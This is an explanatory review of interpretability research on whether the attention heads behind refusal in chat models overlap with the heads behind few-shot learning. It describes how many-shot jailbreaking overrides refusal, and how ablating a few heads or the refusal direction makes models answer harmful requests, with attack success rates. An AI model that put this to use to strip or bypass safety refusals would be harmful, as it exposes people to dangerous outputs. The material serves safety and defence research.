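# Do the attention heads that sustain refusal overlap with the heads that carry in-context learning?

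## What does it mean for refusal and few-shot learning to share attention heads?

Developers train chat models such as Llama and Claude to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. These models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the examples are few. Both behaviours rely on attention heads, small parallel units that carry information from one part of a text to another. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that disabling a single head could make a model answer many requests it had refused. Other researchers have traced few-shot learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, and to function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact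 representation of the task.

A long run of harmful examples in a prompt can override refusal, so it matters whether refusal and few-shot learning use the same attention heads. A defence against such prompts has to act inside the model, and it may act on parts that the model also needs for learning from harmless examples.

### How one attention head works

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer holds a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

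h′ = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

In these equations, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components added. The attention term is a sum with one part per head, so researchers can isolate what a single head contributed. The notation 12.1 means head 1 of layer 12. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

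Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each token up to and including that position, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the keys' dimension and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

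A toy example with three tokens shows how a head computes its output at the third position. Queries, keys and values are single numbers, so the square root that divides the scores is 1, and the residual stream is two numbers wide. The third token's query is 2 and the three keys are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the scores are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The values are 1, 4 and 1, so their weighted average is 3.0. If the output matrix multiplies this by (1, 0.5), the head adds (3.0, 1.5) to the stream, changing it from (1, 1) to (4.0, 2.5).

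Queries and keys settle where the head reads. Values and the output matrix settle what it writes once it has read.

### Three ways to disable a head

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. The three common ways to ablate a single head give different results on the toy head. The table assumes that the head's weighted value averages 2.5 over a reference set of prompts.

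| Condition | Weights on the three tokens | Weighted value | Written to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 3.0 | (3.0, 1.5) |
| Zero ablation | irrelevant | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | irrelevant | 2.5 | (2.5, 1.25) |
| Uniform-attention ablation | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.0 | (2.0, 1.0) |

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This is the bluntest of the three, since it also deletes any constant amount that the head adds on every prompt and that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which keeps the constant part and discards whatever was particular to this prompt. (The term is loose in practice: Zhou and colleagues ran one check in which they replaced a head with the mean of all heads.)

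Uniform-attention ablation removes a head's ability to select among tokens but leaves its values unchanged. Zhou and colleagues do this by multiplying the query or key matrix by a very small number. This shrinks all the attention scores towards zero, so the token at position i attends equally to itself and every earlier token, with a weight of 1/i each. They also tested shrinking the value matrix instead, which is similar to zero ablation.

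The choice of ablation method can decide whether a head looks important. Suppose the three values in the toy example were 2, 2 and 2. The head would output 2 both when intact and under uniform attention, but zero ablation would reduce its output to 0. In a study that used only uniform attention, this head would appear to do nothing.

### Refusal as a direction and as a rate

Developers teach refusal after the main training run, using reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example conversations. Zhou and colleagues summarise the aim as minimising −log p(refusal | harmful request), which means raising the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. The objective does not specify which components of the model should produce the refusal.

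One way to look for refusal inside the model is to compare its activations on two sets of prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. At each layer and position they computed

r = μ − ν

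where μ is the average stream on harmful prompts and ν the average on harmless ones. This difference is the refusal direction. Since every layer and position yields its own candidate, they used separate validation prompts to pick the one vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change. Removing the chosen direction from the stream largely stopped refusal of harmful instructions in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

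We can also use the refusal direction, r, to score a head. If the stream averages (4, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, r is the difference, (3, 0), which points along the first coordinate. The toy head wrote (3.0, 1.5), so the projection of its output onto r is 3.0. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by the size of this projection.

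The single direction is useful but probably incomplete. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can steer refusal without being the only structure that represents it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The choice of prompts matters too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula but groups prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by their content.

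Studies usually measure refusal behaviour by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. They use different classifiers to decide which replies count as harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues search replies for stock refusal phrases and separately have a second model judge whether the content is unsafe, because a reply can avoid the stock phrases and still be gibberish. The surrounding prompt can matter even more. One of their altered models, Llama-2 7B, had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare the intact and ablated models within one study.

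### Learning from examples, and its misuse

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings that "in-context learning" has in the literature. The first is few-shot learning. For example, a prompt shows several English words with their French translations, and the model translates the next word. The second, broader meaning is any improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. The paper measures this as the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th. A head could matter for one and hardly at all for the other, so a finding about "in-context learning heads" depends on which one the study measured.

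Many-shot jailbreaking turns the ability against refusal. It fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model complies with the next one. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, introduced the term for this long-context version; earlier work had studied prompts with only a few examples. On the tasks they tested with the model Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. They also found that the probability of a harmful reply follows a power law in the number of examples n:

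−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C·n^(−α) + K

A lower value on the left-hand side means a harmful reply is more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K sets the minimum value. With invented numbers of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, four examples give a value of 4, or a probability of about 2%, and 64 examples give a value of 1, or about 37%. If C is doubled, the probability still reaches about 37%, but it takes 256 examples. A defence has to bring α close to zero to make further examples useless.

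But harmless tasks also follow power laws of this form, with an α of their own. A defence that lowered α for every kind of example would stop the attack, but it would also break the translation prompt and the summarising, arithmetic and made-up tasks that people specify by example. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) makes a similar point about the simplest remedy, a shorter context window, which would also prevent ordinary users from using long inputs. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery tried to block the attack by adding vectors to a model's activations, but every setting either failed to stop it or also disturbed normal processing of the prompt. Their fine-tuning did better and left performance intact on a harmless task that the model could learn only from examples, so a defence does not have to damage harmless learning from examples.

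Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack relies on the same circuits as in-context learning in general, which might make it hard to protect against one without compromising the other. Their evidence for a shared mechanism is suggestive at best. The two follow similar curves, as they would if they shared a mechanism, but two different mechanisms can both follow a power law. Anil and colleagues showed that two idealised versions of an induction head would yield such a law and left the test in real models to later work. Their conjecture also doesn't settle the question about refusal, because the heads that read harmful examples could be ordinary few-shot heads while different heads sustain refusal.

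### Three hypotheses and what they predict

If the heads are shared, those whose removal most weakens refusal are also those whose removal most weakens few-shot learning. Protecting refusal by fixing or shielding these heads would then reduce few-shot ability. If the heads are separate, developers could change either set alone. The sets could also be separate but feed the same later components, such as an MLP block that reads the refusal and task signals from the residual stream and produces the start of the reply. Harmful examples could then defeat refusal at that later point even with every refusal head intact, so protecting those heads would not fix the weakness.

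An ablation experiment can distinguish these cases if, after each removal, it measures both refusal of plainly harmful requests and few-shot accuracy on harmless tasks.

| Heads or component removed | If heads are shared | If heads are separate | If separate heads feed a common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety heads | refusal and few-shot accuracy both fall | only refusal falls | only refusal falls |
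| Few-shot heads | both fall | only few-shot accuracy falls | only few-shot accuracy falls |
| A later component that both sets feed | no separate prediction | no such component | both fall |

Removing each set of heads separately cannot distinguish the last two columns. Distinguishing them requires either an experiment on the later layers or removing both sets together and checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. A difference would suggest that the two signals interact somewhere, but would not show where.

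Removing enough heads of any kind breaks a model. Huang and colleagues saw overly short or incoherent replies once they had removed about 200 of the 1,024 heads in a typical model. A fair test of shared heads therefore needs a control that removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads. It should also compare accuracy with and without examples in the prompt, because a drop in both is general damage rather than a loss of few-shot learning. Zhou and colleagues judged that removing safety heads does little harm to helpfulness, but their tests were all zero-shot, meaning that the prompts held no examples. Those tests therefore don't show whether safety heads also support few-shot learning.

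Partial overlap is more likely than complete overlap or none, so researchers need ablation with exclusion, which removes the top heads of one kind but spares those that also rank high on the other. If refusal still falls, the shared heads cannot be the whole explanation. A negative result is harder to interpret because other components can compensate for a missing head (self-repair), leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged even though the head contributed to it.

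A head on both lists may do more than one job. The toy head wrote (3.0, 1.5). Its first number lay along the refusal direction, and its second could carry information about a task. Freezing the whole head to protect the first number would also freeze the second, whereas an edit confined to the refusal direction would not change the second. Overlap between heads therefore shows the side effects of intervening on whole heads, and a finer intervention could have fewer.

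## Which attention heads carry few-shot learning?

Researchers have drawn up several lists of few-shot heads that could be compared with refusal heads. The two best-known kinds are induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues tied to in-context learning in 2022, and function-vector heads, which another group described in 2023. Ablations published in 2025 suggest that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, at least in models with more than about a billion parameters. Induction heads still matter for prediction over long texts, and possibly for some few-shot tasks.

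### How an induction circuit works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "red", "lamp", "slow", "red". A model with an induction circuit raises the probability that "lamp" comes next, because "lamp" followed "red" the first time. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "lamp" attends to the token before it and adds information about "red" to the residual stream. The stream at "lamp" now identifies both the token itself and its predecessor.
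2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "red" computes a query from the current token. Its keys depend on each position's predecessor and hardly at all on the token at that position. The key at "lamp" matches the query, so "lamp" receives most of the attention.
3. The induction head's values do depend on the token at the attended position. The head therefore copies information about "lamp" to the stream at the second "red", which makes "lamp" a more likely next token.

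If the text keeps repeating, "lamp" leads to "slow" in the same way. The circuit works for arbitrary tokens, so it can continue a sequence that never occurred in training.

A single ordinary layer cannot do this, because the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, not on what came before them. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

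To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers usually check where each head attends on a repeated random sequence. Random tokens rule out guesses based on familiar phrases. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The induction score of head a on the sequence r is

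S_I(a, r) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where the term inside the sum is the attention that the head pays, from the second copy of a token, to the token that followed the first copy. They scaled the score to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over 1,000 sequences. With only three repeated tokens, a head that put 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 of its attention on the right positions would have a scaled score of 0.7.

This score depends only on where the head attends, so two heads with the same score can write quite different things to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues used a stricter definition, which also requires the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

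### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Part of their evidence came from following 34 models through training and tracking the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period.

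Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from small models of up to six layers. In those without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning they measured appeared to come from induction heads. For their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and relied on the timing and on examples. One induction head in the largest model could match words across English, French and German. Another, given invented lines with category labels, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. That is close to what few-shot learning requires, but a few examples do not show how much of the ability depends on such heads. They rated their own evidence for large models as correlational.

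This measure, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference, may also be a poor guide to few-shot ability. It is the loss on an earlier token minus the loss on a later one, so a higher value means that the extra context helps more. The difference was roughly 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, even though larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks.

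The token-loss difference can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.6 even though both predictions are worse. Similarly, when Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads, the measured in-context learning went up in most cases. Their explanation was that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute.

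### How researchers find function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether anything inside a model represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They looked for heads whose output could restore the right answer when the examples no longer showed the task. The procedure for one head and one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, has three steps:

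1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The format and vocabulary stay the same, but the examples no longer show a consistent relation.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once as it is and once with the head's output replaced by ā, and compare the probability of the right answer.

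The function-vector score is the gain from the replacement:

S_FV(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the right answer, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y. If that probability is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The head's overall score is the average over prompts and tasks.

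Todd and colleagues took the 10 highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 20 in Llama 2 7B, and 100 in Llama 2 70B. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs to get a function vector, then added it to the residual stream while the model processed a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only questions that the model could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers.

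Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream at one layer, GPT-J reached only 9.5% accuracy. The vector built from selected heads had much more effect when added at early or middle layers than at late ones. It seems to specify the task for later components instead of producing the answer directly. The vectors often encode the kind of word the task calls for, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct them.

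At the end of a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the earlier examples, as an induction head would. However, not all of them show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens.

### Comparing the two kinds of head by ablation

A head with a high function-vector score can help restore a correct answer, but the model may not need that head. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters need their induction heads and function-vector heads: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They defined each kind as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score.

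In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the heads in one group also belonged to the other. A model with 1,024 heads has about 20 in each group, so one to three would be shared. The overlap in these five models is small but larger than chance would produce, since two groups of 20 picked at random would share fewer than one head on average.

Heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, outside the top 20 but far above a typical head. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

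Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, removing between 1% and 20% of all heads at a time. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 10 examples per prompt. The function-vector scores for this experiment came from 26 other tasks, so heads were not selected for their effect on the test tasks. The main result also held under zero ablation and when they replaced each head's output with another head's.

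The first experiment removed the top heads on each score without regard to the other score. Removing function-vector heads did more damage, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also hurt more than removing random heads. The two effects converged as more heads were removed. The correlation between the scores could explain this, since removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads.

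Ablation with exclusion deals with this problem. To remove n induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt took the n heads with the highest induction scores that were not in the top 2% for function vectors. They did the reverse when removing function-vector heads. Suppose the five strongest induction heads are A, B, C, D and E, and B and D are also function-vector heads. Removing three induction heads with exclusion then means removing A, C and E.

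With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

This is good evidence that larger models can do without their strongest induction heads on these tasks, as long as the function-vector heads remain, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part. Exclusion spares only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile is still removed with the others. Such heads could be using an induction-like attention pattern to find the examples' answers. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the function-vector score comes from few-shot tasks and the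 induction score comes from random tokens.

The way individual heads change during training suggests that induction heads and function-vector heads are closely related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction is a step towards learning the more complex function-vector mechanism, although this does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout.

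They also considered whether these heads combine induction with other functions, which would lower their induction scores by dividing their attention. But removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still seriously hurt few-shot accuracy. Neither account is settled. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction heads may support few-shot learning early in training and become less important later. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training.

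### Why earlier studies credited induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. When they scored their ablations by token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues may therefore have been right about prediction over long texts, but their result does not carry over to learning a task from ten examples.

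Earlier studies also did not control for the correlation between the two scores, so some of the heads they removed as induction heads may have been carrying function vectors. The most detailed work used small models, where the two kinds of head are closer in importance. A remaining discrepancy is that in Yin and Steinhardt's models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected token-loss difference much more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their small models. The two studies used different models, and only Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that scored high on both measures.

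The strongest opposing evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They measured few-shot accuracy directly, in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so neither the measure nor model size can explain their result. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. In a narrower intervention, they kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt.

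The table gives accuracy (%) on one of their tasks. The model sees ten labelled examples and must decide whether four letters form a repeating pair, as in "X H X H". Guessing gives about 50%.

| Model and share of heads | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
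| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten heads eliminated most of the benefit of the examples. The effect extended to ordinary language tasks, though less consistently. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of heads cut the benefit of examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, the same ablation did no more damage than removing random heads. For most language tasks, accuracy fell more with ten examples than with none, which suggests that the ablation impaired few-shot learning and did not just cause general damage.

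These results are hard to dismiss, but they do not separate the effects of induction heads from those of function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function-vector scores, so the ten or so heads they removed from Llama-3-8B could include some that act as both. Blocking the attention pattern does not resolve this either, because in the letter tasks the block covered the labels of earlier examples, which function-vector heads also attend to.

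The type of task may also matter. Recognising "X H X H" requires comparing tokens within the prompt, while many of the tasks in Todd and colleagues' collection, which Yin and Steinhardt largely reused, depend on a relation the model learned in training, such as the one between a country and its capital. Induction heads could be essential for the letter patterns but not for the capitals. Running ablation with exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would help decide between these explanations.

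### Newer families of heads

Since 2025, researchers have described several more kinds of attention head that contribute to in-context learning. Each research group used its own task and score, and the kinds of head they describe vary widely in how much they overlap with function-vector heads.

Concept induction heads copy whole words or names, while ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept induction heads in four models using words that span several tokens. They measured whether a head's output made a word's second token more likely one step early, before the model had reached the first. A head that does this is probably carrying the whole word. When they removed these heads from Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text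 exactly. When they removed ordinary induction heads instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences that it would normally have repeated word for word.

Concept induction heads partly overlap with function-vector heads. Heads' concept-induction and function-vector scores had a weak positive correlation in all four models, and in both Llama models the same head ranked first on both. As groups, though, the two kinds of heads have different functions. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the concept induction heads' outputs between translation prompts, the model translated a different word but answered in the same language. Transferring the function-vector heads' outputs changed the language but not the word.

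Symbolic induction heads are much closer to function-vector heads. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B triplets of arbitrary tokens that followed the rule ABA or ABB, and had it complete a new triplet. Some early heads represent each token by its role in the pattern. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict whether an A or a B comes next, and later retrieval heads find the actual token. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with the function-vector score but only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same set. But they computed both scores on the same two rules, which probably favours a high correlation. It is less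 clear whether symbolic induction heads would also match function-vector heads identified using translation or antonym tasks.

A causal test on smaller models supports part of this conclusion. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, added a function vector to prompts without examples and raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 86%. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, the vector still gave 65%, and disabling them made no difference on the ABB rule. A function vector can therefore largely replace what these heads normally supply. With the vector added but the retrieval heads disabled, accuracy on ABA fell to 13%, so the vector helps little unless later heads can act on it. The heads were detectable after a single example, when the model was right only 17% of the time, and more examples mostly strengthened their effect.

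Function induction heads show the opposite result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, such as 1+1=3. In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with the same heads' outputs on a prompt with normal sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition. Replacing six random heads had almost no effect. The same six heads also contributed to other tasks with a shifted answer, including a simple letter cipher and addition in base 8.

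The outputs of these heads behave like function vectors, in that adding them to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt raises the answer by one. Yet in Llama 2 7B, none of the function induction heads are on Todd and colleagues' list. They are in layers 29 to 31, whereas all the heads on that list come before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suspect that both groups belong to one broader mechanism, and that the late heads become active only when a task needs a second step after the model has computed an initial answer. If so, a function-vector score based on one-step tasks will not identify them.

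Even within one model, which heads count as in-context learning heads depends on the score, the tasks used to compute it and the cutoff. In Llama 2 7B, the top function-vector head is also the top concept induction head, but the heads that handle altered sums are not on Todd and colleagues' list of function-vector heads and are in a different part of the network. For few-shot accuracy on simple language tasks, the evidence is strongest for function-vector heads, so they are the most useful starting point for a comparison with safety heads. Even if these heads don't overlap with safety heads, the heads that other few-shot tasks need might.

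## How much does refusal depend on a few attention heads?

In some chat models, disabling fewer than ten attention heads makes the model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. The clearest results come from Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across studies and models, the number of heads ranges from one to several dozen, depending on whether researchers pick new heads for every request, what they do to those heads, and how large the model is.

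### Choosing heads separately for each request

Zhou and colleagues disable one head at a time and compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Ships(q, h) = Σₜ p(t) · log[p(t) / p₋ₕ(t)]

Here q is a harmful request, p(t) is the intact model's probability that token t comes next, and p₋ₕ(t) is the same probability with head h disabled. A head with no effect scores 0. Safety-trained models begin most refusals similarly, so Zhou and colleagues reason that any change in these probabilities suggests a shift towards answering.

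That assumption can fail. Suppose a model has only three ways to open its reply, two of which begin a refusal.

| Condition | First refusal opening | Second refusal opening | Compliant opening | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Head A disabled | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Head B disabled | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.09 |

Head B scores more than twice as high as head A, but the model still refuses 95% of the time without head B. A high score therefore suggests that refusal may depend on a head, but doesn't establish it. To test for this dependence, Zhou and colleagues disabled the top-scoring head, let the model write replies of up to 128 tokens, and measured the attack success rate.

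The tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which share a base model, and requests from three public collections (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct). For each request, uniform-attention ablation was applied only to the head with the highest Ships score. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna.

They judged replies with a list of refusal phrases. A reply counted as a success if it contained none of the phrases, was at least 32 tokens long and was not repetitive. Like other phrase lists, this one can count off-topic replies as successes. It also counts some harmful answers as refusals, because it includes ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible".

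The prompt format may also have made refusal easier to break. Zhou and colleagues replaced each model's own chat format with a bare query-and-answer layout that had no system prompt. The version of Llama-2 that Arditi and colleagues altered refused far more often with its default system prompt than without it, so the 64% might be lower in a deployed chatbot.

Each request could also have a different top head, so disabling one head per request could mean disabling many different heads in total. The effect did not grow steadily as Zhou and colleagues disabled more of each request's top heads. On Malicious Instruct, disabling one head raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 66 percentage points, disabling two raised it by 28 points, and disabling five raised it by 56 points. They report that removing too many heads makes a model produce nonsense, which their judge counts as a failed attack,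 but this does not explain why the rate was higher with five heads disabled than with two. Another possible explanation is that Ships scores each head alone, so two high-scoring heads may not have a large effect as a pair.

Huang and colleagues also choose heads afresh for each request, but they can score every head in a single run of the intact model. They take each head's output O at the last token of the prompt and project it onto the refusal direction r:

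s = |O · r| / ‖r‖

The toy head, which wrote (3.0, 1.5), scores 3.0. A head that wrote (−3.0, 1.5) would also score 3.0, because the formula ignores the sign. But that head moves the stream away from refusal, so removing it should make the model refuse more. If the top-ranked heads include some of this kind, removing them counteracts the effect of removing the others, and the method may have to remove more heads than it would with a signed score.

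Huang and colleagues then zero-ablated the highest-scoring heads, up to 200 at a time, in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. They gave the models 50 AdvBench requests and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. Removing a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful replies. In one example, Llama-3 refused a request when intact but answered it in detail with 50 heads removed.

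As more heads were removed, Qwen more often replied that it was not sure what the user meant. It gave no such replies with 50 heads removed, but they made up 4% of its replies with 100 removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A harmfulness classifier is likely to label such replies safe, so a lower harmfulness rate with many heads removed would be a sign of confusion. Huang and colleagues also caution against reading these replies as a recovery of safety.

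Fifty heads are about 5% of the 1,024 in Llama-3 8B, so this is a much weaker case of dependence on "a few heads" than Zhou and colleagues' single head. Comparing the result with removing 50 random heads is also more important when this many are removed. However, in Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 requests, so the sets chosen for different requests overlap considerably.

### Using the same heads for every request

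If refusal really depends on a few heads, one fixed set should work for all harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a set with a second version of Ships, which measures how disabling a head changes the model's activations over a whole collection of requests:

1. Run the intact model on every request and stack the residual-stream vectors from the top layer into a matrix, one row per request.
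2. Use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern has a list of weights, one per request, which gives how strongly each request shows it.
3. Repeat both steps with head h disabled.
4. Compare the strongest few patterns from the two runs by the angles between the spaces that their weights span.

The score is the sum of these angles:

Ships(Q, h) = Σᵢ arccos σᵢ

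where Q is the collection of requests and σᵢ measures how well the i-th pair of matched directions agrees, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Take a case with two requests and one pattern. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) in the intact model and (1, 0) with the head disabled, their dot product is 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. If the weights do not change, the angle is 0.

Like the first version, this score responds to any change, whether or not it makes the model comply. It also uses no harmless requests for comparison. A head that the model needs to read any kind of text could score highly, so the attack success rate is again needed to confirm the choice.

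To find groups of heads, Zhou and colleagues use a greedy search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm). It scores every head and keeps the highest-scoring one, then disables that head together with each remaining head and keeps the highest-scoring pair. It keeps adding heads this way until the group reaches a chosen size, usually no more than five. Finding three heads in a model with 1,024 takes 3,069 tests, while testing every possible trio would take about 178 million. However, the search can miss heads that matter only in combination. It took six GPU hours because the scores do not require full replies. Zhou and colleagues estimate that methods that generate a reply for each test would take about 850.

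In Llama-2, disabling three heads found this way gave an attack success rate of 72%. An earlier method reached 73% by changing about 5% of the model's parameters, while this one changed about 0.018%. (The percentage counts only the altered weights; three heads are 0.3% of all the heads.)

Most of the effect came from the first head. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose as the fixed group grew.

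| Model and collection | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Malicious Instruct | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Llama-2, JailbreakBench | 58 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | 13 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | 24 | 29 | 41 | 35 | 36 |

On Malicious Instruct, disabling one fixed head raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 63 points, while choosing a new head for every request raised it by 66. Llama-2 therefore depends on a single head even when the same head is disabled for every request. Zhou and colleagues also disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn. Most had a negligible effect, and the few that clearly raised the attack success rate when disabled were the same on both collections.

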